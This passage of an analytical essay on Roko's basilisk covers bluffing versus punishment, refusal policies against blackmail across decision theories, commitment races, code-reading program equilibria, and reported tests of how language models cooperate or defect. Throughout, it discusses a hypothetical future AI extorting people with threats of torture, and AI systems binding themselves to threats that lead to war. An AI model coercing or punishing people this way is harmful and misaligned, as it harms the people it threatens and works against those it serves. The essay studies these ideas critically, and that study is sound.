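Kavka's country can't rely on a bluff because spies or leaks would probably give it away, whereas nobody can spy on an AI that does not exist yet. Kavka thought bluffs were likely to fail when the threatener was a poor liar or a group that had to decide together, or when the other side was shrewd and knew the threatener well. He expected bluffing to be a promising option in most other cases, so he thought real examples of his paradox would be rare.

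Yudkowsky makes the same argument in his 2014 statement, where he compares it with the prisoner's dilemma. Each player would most like to defect while the other trusts them and cooperates. A player who knows this will cooperate only with strong evidence that the other won't defect. In the basilisk's case, defecting means not torturing anyone. Yudkowsky thinks that two AIs with detailed knowledge of each other might overcome the problem, but that no human has the knowledge needed to be blackmailed in this way. One reader of the LessWrong post agreed about humans but worried about what might happen once advanced AI exists and that protection no longer applies.

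Roko's defender can still say that human reasoning about rational agents has some connection to the truth. If a superintelligence would punish people, it would presumably have a good argument for doing so, and the strength of that argument might make people who thought about the matter slightly more likely to believe in the threat. They would then be doing slightly better than guessing, which is enough if V is large enough.

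This is the best case for a genuine punisher, but it assumes that people who believe in the threat will help. They might instead try to stop anyone from building the AI, as Roko himself wanted. If belief in the threat lowered the chance of creation from 50% to 49%, the AI would be worse off if people recognised it as a real punisher, and the better their judgement, the worse off it would be. Someone who reasons carefully about the threat will also notice that a bluff would work just as well, and so have less reason to believe it. The bracket may not be exactly zero, but nobody has given a reason to think it is positive.

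### Could a benevolent AI torture people?

The reasoning above doesn't assume that the AI is kind, although Roko's AI is supposed to be, because it follows coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Roko called the injustice of punishing donors "oh-so-very utilitarian".

Yudkowsky rejects this. In a reply that RationalWiki quotes in *Roko's basilisk*, he says that a Friendly AI (his term for one with humane goals) torturing people who hadn't helped it exist "has probability ~0". He adds that if he had expected a design to behave that way, he would have built a different AI. He assumes that the designers succeed in giving the AI humane goals, so his answer doesn't rule out punishment by an AI whose designers failed. But such an AI would have no need to carry out the punishment if a bluff were enough to make people help it.

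Roko was right that a utilitarian might accept the suffering of a few people to save a great many. An AI that arrived even a week earlier might save a million lives. But a utilitarian judges an act by its consequences, and by the time the AI can torture anyone, those lives have already been saved or lost, so torture would only add suffering. Kavka noticed the same difficulty in nuclear deterrence, where a utilitarian may have a duty to intend to retaliate, but a rational utilitarian can't form that intention because she knows retaliating would do more harm than good.

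A utilitarian AI that followed UDT could reply that it judges whole policies, and that a policy of torture would have saved lives. It would still have to compare that policy with bluffing. If fear of the AI brings its arrival forward by a week, it does so whether or not the torture ever happens. For an AI that cares about people, C includes the victims' suffering as well as computing time, so the more humane the AI is, the stronger its reason not to punish them.

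Kavka's defence of deterrence would not help Roko either. Kavka allowed large benefits to override other moral considerations only if the plan carried at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. The country in his example will probably never have to retaliate, because its threat will probably work. Roko imagined an AI that punishes perhaps half of the people who had tried to reduce existential risk, so the evil would be a large and expected part of the plan.

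CEV also seems unlikely to lead to such a policy. The AI is supposed to take its goals from humanity, and hardly anyone gives away all of their disposable income. After thinking better and learning more, people would have to conclude that almost everyone who had understood existential risk deserved torture, themselves included. Many people approve of harsh punishment for serious crimes, but they don't usually consider spending some of their own money a serious crime.

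### How language models decide

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a set of questions to test how today's language models reason about problems like Newcomb's. The questions test separately whether a model can work out what each decision theory recommends and which recommendation it prefers. More capable models tended to prefer the answers of evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7.

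There is not enough evidence to conclude that the models are turning into the sort of agent Roko described. In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong review of Anthropic's report on the model, Emery Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential decision theory (EDT). Cooper thought that functional decision theory (FDT) would give the same answer as EDT on 13 of them, so those 13 could not be used to tell which theory the model was closer to.

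Cooper set aside another 16 questions because a model could give the "CDT" answer without agreeing with CDT. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. That counts as a "CDT" answer, but it might only mean the model didn't think the matter was worth a warning.

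Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour instead of opinions by having nine models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar its partner was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When they did not mention similarity, eight of the nine defected almost every time. With the scores, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. The models' written reasoning suggests that they were mostly pursuing their own payoff, assuming that a similar partner would probably make the same choice.

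The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score, as CDT recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its games, but never at 100%. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

In a further test, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the similarity score came from random die rolls or coin tosses, which have no bearing on how a partner will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified the score as irrelevant, and even those two sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. A logical decision theorist cooperates with a copy because both run the same procedure, whereas some of these models cooperated because of a score unrelated to their partner's procedure.

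Models also differ in what they do when cooperating no longer benefits them, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to the problem of follow-through. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports on 25 models from seven companies playing 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. A selfish player does best by defecting in the last round, because there is no future cooperation to protect. Some models cooperated until the last round and then defected, some cooperated to the end, and others defected throughout.

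We can learn very little about a future superintelligence from these results. The models learned from human writing, which includes decades of argument about Newcomb's problem, and their choices vary with the company that made them and the wording of the question. Their developers will also have replaced them many times before anyone builds a singleton, if anyone ever does. Even a model that firmly preferred EDT or FDT would not necessarily punish people, because under either theory it would first have to conclude that punishing worked better than bluffing. The games also tested only whether the models would cooperate with a partner, not whether they would hurt someone after a threat had failed.

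## Whether it is rational to give in to such a threat

Someone who thought that a future AI might punish her could still be wrong to give in, because people with a reputation for giving in tend to receive more threats. If she instead has a refusal policy, a settled disposition never to give in, nobody can gain by threatening her. Some threats arrive anyway, and decision theorists disagree about what she should do then.

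### Threats, promises and warnings

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling distinguished threats from warnings by what the speaker would want to do if the other person did not comply. Suppose a landlord tells a tenant that he will evict her if she is late with the rent again. If someone else is waiting to move in at a higher rent, this is a warning, because the landlord would want to evict her anyway. If the flat would stand empty, it is a threat, because he is committing himself to something he would rather not do. A promise also commits the speaker to something he may later prefer not to do, but it is something the other person wants, and he has to do it if the other person complies. He has to carry out a threat only if the other person does not comply.

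Nozick looked at the matter from the recipient's side in his essay "Coercion" (1969). His test takes the normal and expected course of events as a baseline and compares it with what will happen to the recipient if she doesn't comply. A gunman who demands a woman's wallet is threatening her because, without him, she would have kept both her wallet and her life. A proposal that improves on the baseline is an offer. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls such accounts "coercee-focused" and notes that most concentrated philosophical work on coercion since Nozick's essay has taken this form.

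The baseline for telling a threat from an offer is sometimes unclear. In one of Nozick's cases, a slave owner who beats a slave every day says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because it gives the slave a way to avoid a beating, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat or own him. Nozick used the baseline that the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Critics objected to making the distinction depend so heavily on the recipient's preferences.

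Anyone with a refusal policy has to settle such questions, because refusing the wrong things can be disastrous. In Parfit's desert, the driver will leave the traveller behind unless he can sincerely promise to pay her $1,000. A traveller who thinks that drivers owe stranded people a free lift may regard this as a threat, refuse on principle and die. Ignoring warnings can be just as disastrous. The state also enforces laws partly by threatening to punish people who break them, so someone who refused to give in to any threat would have to ignore speed limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion describes the usual justification for such enforcement, which is that it lets people cooperate and live together peacefully.

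Schelling's distinction is more useful here than Nozick's. The person being threatened needs to ask whether the other party would still harm her if they knew she would never comply. The police will fine a speeding driver even if they know he will never slow down, so he gains nothing by refusing. But a blackmailer who only wants money has no reason to threaten or harm someone he knows will never pay.

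Roko's AI would be making a threat by either test. By the time it could punish people, doing so would use up resources and gain it nothing, and those people would be better off if it had no such policy. An AI whose goal was to hurt certain people would be dangerous, but it would not be making a threat in Schelling's sense, and a policy of refusing to give in would not stop it.

### Blackmail by computer program

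Yudkowsky and Soares use a problem they call the mechanical blackmail to show how different decision theories handle threats. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim, and she has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. When the program starts, it sends the victim a letter, and only the victim can stop it, by sending the blackmailer $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are always right.

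A victim who follows causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT) pays, because the program is already running when he reads the letter and he will lose $1,000 if he pays or $1,000,000 if he refuses. The blackmailer can work this out in advance, so she knows that she can safely blackmail either victim.

A victim who follows functional decision theory (FDT) considers what would happen if her decision procedure responded to such a letter by paying or by refusing. If it would pay, the blackmailer will have foreseen this and run the program, and she loses $1,000. If it would refuse, the blackmailer will have foreseen that and not run the program, so she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, so she never receives the letter.

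EDT has a further weakness, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with a different letter. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether this is true and writes to ask her for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. If she follows EDT, she pays, because once she has the letter, paying is proof that her house has no termites. Followers of CDT and FDT keep their money, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. The predictor isn't threatening her, since it has no power over the termites either.

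### Refusing before the threat arrives

A follower of CDT can see that he would be better off as someone who refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that he would pay to bind himself to refuse before the blackmailer makes her prediction. So it may seem that CDT's followers can solve the problem just by adopting a refusal policy early enough.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case in which this remedy fails, called the retro-blackmail problem. A wealthy AI system trades on the stock market. A researcher has written a virus that would cost him and the AI at least $150 million each, and once he has released it, it can be deactivated only if the AI pays $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay, which he predicts by studying a stolen copy of its original code. After the theft, but before he decides, the AI can rewrite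 itself so that it will always refuse.

An AI that follows CDT turns the opportunity down, because changing itself now can't physically change the copy of its old code that the researcher is studying. If that code leads him to expect payment, he will release the virus whatever the AI does, and an AI that had rewritten itself would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. If he expects a refusal, he won't release the virus, so the AI had no need to rewrite itself. The researcher can work out from the old code that the AI will reason like this, and he releases the virus. If the AI were certain that he expected it to pay, it would spend up to $49 million to avoid the change that would have protected it.

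An AI that follows a logical decision theory treats the stolen copy of its code as carrying out the same reasoning it does. If it decides to rewrite itself, the researcher will have seen from the old code that it would, and he will not release the virus.

Soares and Fallenstein use the example to argue that choosing good policies is not enough. An agent using a version of CDT that picks the best policy in advance would refuse ordinary blackmail but still pay in this case, because it would treat the copy's behaviour as independent of its own. CDT supports precommitment only as protection against predictions that the commitment can physically affect.

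### When refusing is worth it

Unlike the blackmailers in these problems, real ones sometimes threaten people who will refuse, either by mistake or because they don't care who their victims are. Suppose that giving in to a threat costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, as in the mechanical blackmail. Suppose also that a fraction *q* of the threats made to someone who pays would have been made even to someone who always refuses. For each threat the payer faces, the payer loses $1,000 and the refuser loses an average of *q* × $1,000,000, so refusing is better only if *q* is below one in a thousand.

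| Share of threats made anyway (*q*) | Average loss from always paying | Average loss from always refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this arithmetic. Their FDT follower refuses to pay when the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, even after she receives a letter proving that the blackmailer has made a mistake. They say she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. This must be a misprint for 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing would cost her only $110 on average.

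How well a refusal policy works therefore depends on how well blackmailers choose their victims. If one in every 200 of them picked victims at random, *q* would be at least 0.5%, and refusing would cost at least five times as much as paying. Against a criminal who runs the program on everyone, *q* is 100%, and refusing costs vastly more than paying. The policy works better when the harm is closer in size to the demand. If the blackmailer wants $1,000 and can do only $5,000 of damage, refusing is worthwhile as long as fewer than one in five of the threats would come anyway.

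A defender of Roko's argument can use this as an argument against refusing. The punishment Roko imagined is so much worse than losing some money that the break-even value of *q* would be tiny, so even a very small chance of an AI that punished people regardless would seem to make paying safer.

But the table assumes that paying always works. This holds for the mechanical blackmail, where the program stops when the money arrives, but an AI that punishes people whether or not this influences them might punish donors too. In the table, a higher *q* raises the loss from refusing and leaves the loss from paying at $1,000. With an AI of unknown motives, both losses would rise, so the comparison gives no clear reason to pay.

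### The case against refusing

Many academic philosophers think that refusing is irrational once a threat has arrived. Schwarz imagines a man with a secret that would ruin him if it came out. A blackmailer who is very good at predicting people, but not perfect, asks him for a single payment of $1. The victim is certain he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing won't discourage anyone in future. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but Schwarz finds that irrelevant to someone who already has been.

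The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). His principle of Guaranteed Payoffs says that someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. He tests FDT against it with a story in which the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated her and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the prediction was that she would take the right box, so the bomb is in the left.

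CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death, because if the agent's decision procedure output "left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken the left box too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100.

The calculation is like the one for blackmail. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left box carries one chance in 10²⁴ of a horrible death, while taking the right box costs $100 for certain. Taking the left box is the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10²⁶. People accept much larger risks to save much less than $100 when they drive across town to a cheaper shop. MacAskill objects that this calculation doesn't matter to someone who can already see the bomb.

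The AI researcher Abram Demski answered in the comments below MacAskill's essay. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should also say how an agent would come to be in it. The story about the bomb includes the predictor's error rate, so it also implies all the cases in which there was no bomb, and Demski counts those cases when he judges a policy. MacAskill had objected that judging by earlier probabilities would lead to silly results. For example, someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found she prefers hummus would have to choose avocado. Demski replied that the best policy, even by the earlier probabilities, is to choose whichever she turns out to prefer.

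Another commenter noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If she saw no bomb, then anyone who does see one knows the predictor made a mistake, and updateless decision theory (UDT) also recommends paying the $100. So the example counts against logical decision theories only if the simulated person also saw a bomb.

The LessWrong user dxu defended FDT against Schwarz on different grounds, arguing that the person reading the blackmail letter might be the real victim or only a hypothetical version whose reaction the blackmailer is considering. If she would refuse, the real victim probably never gets a letter, so the reader is probably hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

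The two sides disagree about how to compare decision theories, not about the arithmetic. In a reply to another commenter, Schwarz agreed that selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test. He would compare how well people do in the problems they actually face, however those problems arose, and by that standard selfish followers of causal decision theory usually do better. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

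The critics have a stronger objection to how FDT determines which events depend on a decision. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two calculators are doing different sums if the foreign sign means "negative", but the same sum in different notation if it means "positive". MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about whether two machines run the same procedure until someone interprets their output. He also argues that a predictor need not model anyone's reasoning. She might just know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, in which case FDT would probably give the same advice as CDT.

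Neal is also unsure whether FDT ever does better than CDT if a simulation accurate enough to be conscious makes CDT recommend taking one box too. A human blackmailer who guesses from her victim's job and bank balance is certainly not running the victim's decision procedure, so a real policy of refusal has to rely mostly on reputation, which CDT already takes into account.

There is more agreement about what sort of person to be. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that followed CDT but cared about more than its own payoff. A man proud enough to prefer ruining his blackmailer to paying her will refuse under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. MacAskill suggests using CDT to judge characters as well as acts. Paying may then be the right act even though the right character to have is one that would refuse. *Reframing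 LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a post from July 2026, tries to reconcile the two camps by treating refusal as cooperation with one's past self, which need not be part of decision theory.

MacAskill and Schwarz are persuasive about the single case in which a mistaken threat has arrived and nothing else is at stake. Very few people would let themselves be ruined to save $1. But their objection depends on the threat having already arrived, and nobody has received one from the basilisk.

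### Racing to commit

If people can protect themselves by committing to refuse, blackmailers can try to commit first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents who choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about, as both bullies and cowards. They are bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards because they give in to any credible threat unless they are worried enough about their reputation. When two of them meet, each gains by committing first. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

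Who commits "first", in Kokotajlo's sense, depends on what each agent knows, not on clock time. An agent loses the race if it learns about the other's commitment before making its own, because it will then adapt to it. This puts pressure on agents to commit before they have thought very much. He imagines two AI systems that each decide, after a little thought about game theory, to severely punish anyone who bullies them. Their formulas for a fair share differ slightly, so one sees a demand as reasonable when the other sees it as bullying. When they meet years later, they end up in an all-out war that neither wanted.

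People rarely fight such wars, partly because they find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo has a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and he asks how badly that would have gone if she had been able to commit to it. An AI could commit by changing its code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that binding commitments would help AI systems trust each other but would also make their threats more credible. Such commitments could even help ordinary criminals, since ransomware victims are more likely to pay a hacker who can guarantee to restore their data.

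Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He used the ultimatum game, in which two players share $10 if they agree how to split it and get nothing if they don't. He considers $5 each fair. If the other player insists on $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player can then expect slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, which is less than they would have got by asking for an equal split. Making the demand earlier or more stubbornly doesn't raise that expected amount.

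*Probabilistic Negotiation* explains why he doesn't simply refuse. The other player may have made an honest mistake about what is fair, and there is no need to wipe out everything they stood to gain. The larger the demand, the more often both players get nothing. Someone who sincerely thought $5.50 was fair would still get a deal about 91% of the time, while someone who demanded $9 would get one just under 56% of the time.

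The same approach makes blackmail easier to resist than the earlier table suggests. In the mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim doesn't, so she loses money on average if the victim refuses about one time in a thousand. A blackmailer who can predict this has no financial reason to send the letter. If a careless one sends it anyway, this victim loses about $2,000 on average, far less than the $1,000,000 a strict refuser would lose.

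This works because publication would hurt the blackmailer badly. If carrying out the threat would barely hurt the threatener, occasional refusals won't deter them. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, the money is worth 50 to Bob and punishing Alice costs him 1, so she would have to refuse at least 98% of the time to deter him. Roko's AI is more like Bob than like the mechanical blackmailer, so in practice only a policy of nearly always refusing would deter it.

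Yudkowsky has not solved the general problem. He said later in the same discussion that he was describing what a solution would have to look like, and that he didn't know how to resolve a basic difficulty. His rule assumes that the other player cares about the average payoff, but a player who had already committed to demanding $6 from everyone would keep demanding it even at a loss. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligence could resist such pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. He now claims only that, if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, his method would stop the overlap from leading to disaster.

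### What nobody has proved

No one has proved that any logical decision theory makes its followers immune to blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that they know of no fair problem in which FDT does systematically worse than a rival, and they can't yet define "fair" formally. They also say they don't know whether FDT is the best decision theory, or how to define "best" formally. Logical decision theories still lack a satisfactory account of what would be true if a procedure had a different output, which makes it hard to state precisely what a proof of immunity would have to show.

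Researchers have since published formal results on related questions. Sjölander proves that a new theory, which he calls personal decision theory, is optimal under certain assumptions. Its followers choose the act they believe would give them the highest payoff. He measures optimality by how well a whole population would do if everyone had to follow the same theory. The proof does not cover blackmail.

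*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a learning program that solves a version of Newcomb's problem with $10 in the opaque box. The predictor reads the program's policy, and the experimenters vary the predictor's accuracy from chance to perfect. The program consistently finds the best policy, but its designers gave it full information about the rewards, and the experiment involved no extortion.

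A defence against exploitation may not work as intended, even if it sounds sensible. In 2022, Andrew Critch and colleagues described a program that can read another program's code and defects if it can prove that, if it cooperated, the other program would defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that this program defects against everyone, including a partner that always cooperates, with which Critch and colleagues had expected it to cooperate.

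The program searches for a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, you defect", which is logically the same as "either I defect or you do". A proof that the program itself will defect would also prove this statement, so finding one would make the program defect. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Given enough room to search, the program therefore finds a proof that it will defect, and it defects even when its partner would have cooperated.

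### Two routes to the same advice

The disagreement between CDT and the logical theories makes no practical difference for the basilisk. A follower of CDT pays a blackmailer only when paying will physically prevent some harm. If Roko's AI also followed CDT, it would have no reason to punish anyone once it existed, so donating would prevent nothing. If it followed a logical theory, a donor would have to consider paying only if he had good reason to expect punishment, and such an AI would do better to bluff than to punish.

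A policy of refusing threats gives a different reason not to give in. Someone with this policy can grant, for the sake of argument, that the AI's decision is linked to what people predict about it. The threat works only if the AI can expect her to give in, and an AI that understands her well enough to predict her response would predict that she will refuse. It would gain nothing by threatening her, and carrying out the threat would be a waste.

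The AI might still want to punish people who refuse, because sparing them would lead more people to refuse instead of giving in. It would then be in a commitment race with people living now. In such a race, as Kokotajlo describes it, the side that learns about the other's commitment and adapts to it loses. A future AI could study records of what people did, but nobody alive can observe what it has decided, so the people who refuse are ahead if there is a race at all.

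The retro-blackmail problem doesn't arise here either. The researcher in that problem used code he had stolen before the AI could change itself, but a future AI would use records that include whatever a person decides today. Deciding to refuse now would physically affect those records, so even a follower of CDT can adopt a refusal policy without giving up the theory.

The two routes depend on opposite assumptions about whether an AI's later choices can affect what people do today. If they can't, the AI has no reason to punish people for what they did. If they can, then people's decision to refuse can also affect what the AI chooses. An AI that would punish people in either case is still conceivable, but so is one that would punish them for giving in.

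A person who is unsure which decision theory is right can therefore keep her money without resolving the question. She doesn't need unusual willpower, and it doesn't matter if she has wavered or once gave something out of fear. A policy of refusal works better the firmer it is, but the argument from causal decision theory doesn't depend on her resolve, because it is about what the AI would gain by punishing her.

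## Whether a person can know enough to be threatened

Roko's argument works only if two decisions, perhaps made decades apart, depend on each other. The AI has to treat people according to what they did, which would be fairly easy for an AI with good records. But people also have to act according to what the AI will actually do. For that, they need a model of the AI accurate enough that they would expect it to spare everyone if it were going to. Friendly acausal dealings, such as the trade between the two gardeners, have the same requirement. The clearest examples of agents who know this much about each other are computer programs.

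### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it chooses. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) assigns each player a payoff of 2 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its owner gets 3 and the other player gets nothing.

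Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Both then cooperate and get 2. If one player switched to a program that always defects, the texts would no longer match, so the other program would defect too, and the player who switched would get 1. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, and Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the text-matching program back to 1984. Even a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) could submit it, because its text physically reaches the other program and affects what that program does.

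Text-matching is fragile. If one player adds a harmless comment to the code, the programs no longer match and both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) therefore describes programs that look for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version with a limited search, which they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In outline, it runs like this:

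```
read the other program's code
search all proofs up to k characters long
if one proves that the other program will cooperate with this one:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because a sound system of logic can't prove something false. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and academics what two copies would do, around 95% guessed that the proof searches would run out and both would defect.

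The proof relies on a version of Löb's theorem and uses a sentence that refers to itself: "If the programs verify this sentence, they will cooperate." Suppose they verify it. They can then verify that they have done so, and therefore that both will cooperate. Each program cooperates once it has verified that the other will, so the sentence is true. This reasoning is itself a proof of the sentence, and with a large enough *k* the programs can find it. They have then verified the sentence, so they cooperate.

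The opposite program cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other for much the same reason, even though it looks more trusting.

These programs must be able to analyse the code they read. DUPOC defects against a program whose code is too tangled for it to analyse, even if that program would have cooperated. When proofs are limited to ten characters, the program that cooperates by default can't prove that a program which always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets nothing. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof.

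In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models play open-source games by writing programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that programs can be fully transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot.

### Imagining an AI and modelling its decision

Yudkowsky thinks people know far too little for Roko's argument to work. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reproduces a 2014 statement in which he explains that, under his decision theory, two agents have to know certain things about each other even when both are trying to cooperate. He says that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" has the knowledge needed to be blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying to arrange it. He also asks why anyone would try, when success would only give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats.

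The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* agrees that following through on the threat would require much shared information and trust between the AI and its victim, and that neither seems to exist. Yudkowsky said there were other obstacles but did not describe them, in case his reasoning was flawed. Nobody else can assess them, so they should count for little.

According to the LessWrong post, making a specific deal with a superintelligence would mean simulating it in great detail, and "a human vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count." The post suggests having at least a planet-sized brain before trying.

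Imagining something in more detail does not make it a model of the real thing. Suppose someone draws a calculator with 7,336 on its screen. If the true answer to 6,288 + 1,048 were different, a working calculator would show a different number, but the drawing would stay the same. The person could spend months adding buttons and shading, and the drawing would still not do the sum. Similarly, someone who has spent months imagining an AI that punishes people has a more detailed picture, but the picture would be the same if the real AI were going to leave everyone alone. Some frightened readers worry that they have already thought about the AI in too much detail, but the extra thinking has given them no information about what it will decide.

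A commenter on the post adds that understanding a decision theory is different from following it. Someone can understand every step of an argument about logical decision theories and still make her decisions in the ordinary human way.

### The reply that a rough grasp is enough

Some worried readers on LessWrong think Yudkowsky overstates how much a person must know to be threatened. A post from April 2026, which the site's users voted down, argues that whether a superintelligence punished people would depend only on the argument for punishing them, which a person can understand without understanding most of the AI's mind. The post adds that if a logical decision theory is right, the same reasoning determines both what the person expects and what the AI does. So if the AI could discard the argument, the person would have been wrong to find it convincing.

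Another worried reader compared the AI to a chess program. Nobody can predict the exact moves of a program much stronger than they are, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen. Newcomb's problem also seems to support the reply, because the agent who faces the boxes doesn't know how the predictor works.

These readers are right that acausal dealings don't require perfect knowledge, though they do require some knowledge of the other agent. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with at least some probability *q*, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. For large enough *k*, two copies both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, which is 80% if *q* is 90%. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies programs that cooperate with opponents similar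 but not identical to them. In the experiments in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, giving programs more information about each other let them sustain more cooperation.

### Who is the predictor?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs to know only the predictor's record and her rule for filling the box, because the predictor knows so much about the agent.

In Roko's argument, the AI chooses last, like the agent facing the boxes in Newcomb's problem. The predictors are people living now, who have to foresee what the AI will choose.

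| | Newcomb's problem | Roko's basilisk |
|---|---|---|
| Who predicts | An expert who has studied the agent | People living before the AI exists |
| Who then chooses | The agent facing the boxes | The AI |
| The predictor's record | 99% correct | None |
| What the chooser knows about the predictor | Her record and her rule | That people could only guess |

If the predictor could only guess, the agent should take both boxes, even under evidential decision theory (EDT). For the AI, taking both boxes would mean keeping whatever it had gained from people's fear without spending resources to punish anyone.

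A defender of the reply could reverse the roles, making the person the agent and the AI the predictor. With enough records, the AI might know almost perfectly what she had done. But the agent in Newcomb's problem also knows the predictor's rule. Otherwise the agent would have no reason to take only one box, because the predictor might just as well reward people who take both. Likewise, someone who wants to escape punishment has to know what the AI punishes. If she assumes that it punishes people who didn't help, she is assuming what she was supposed to find out.

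The April post's claim that one piece of reasoning determines both decisions has a similar gap. The two calculators agree only because they do the same sum. The AI's calculation would include its goals, the cost of punishing, its own decision theory, its opinion of human predictors, and probably other things nobody has thought of. Leaving out any of these could change the answer, as the possibility of bluffing shows. Most of the computer scientists asked about DUPOC got it wrong even with a full description of a very short program, and someone guessing what a superintelligence will do has no code to study.

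The chess comparison fails for the same reason. People can predict that a chess program will protect its queen because they know the rules and that the program is designed to win. Nobody knows the goals of a future superintelligence. The safest general prediction is that it won't give up resources for nothing, which is a reason to doubt that it would punish anyone.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves a more general result. Suppose each player can replace its program with one that acts differently but looks identical to the other player. A program can respond only to what it can detect, so the stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are the same as those of the ordinary game, as though the programs couldn't read each other.

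The theorem assumes that both players can make such a change, and a person can't, because the AI may have records of what she did. But the theorem's reasoning still applies to the AI, because someone living now can't tell an AI that will punish her from one that is bluffing.

A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asked why strong knowledge should matter if torture made people even slightly more likely to cooperate. As the earlier figures for a bluffing AI showed, a slight effect would be enough if the stakes were high enough, so Yudkowsky's claim about everyone on Earth is an unproven judgement. But the commenter's question assumes that the effect exists, and nobody has explained how people's beliefs about the AI could reflect its real decision.

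### Norms shared by many minds

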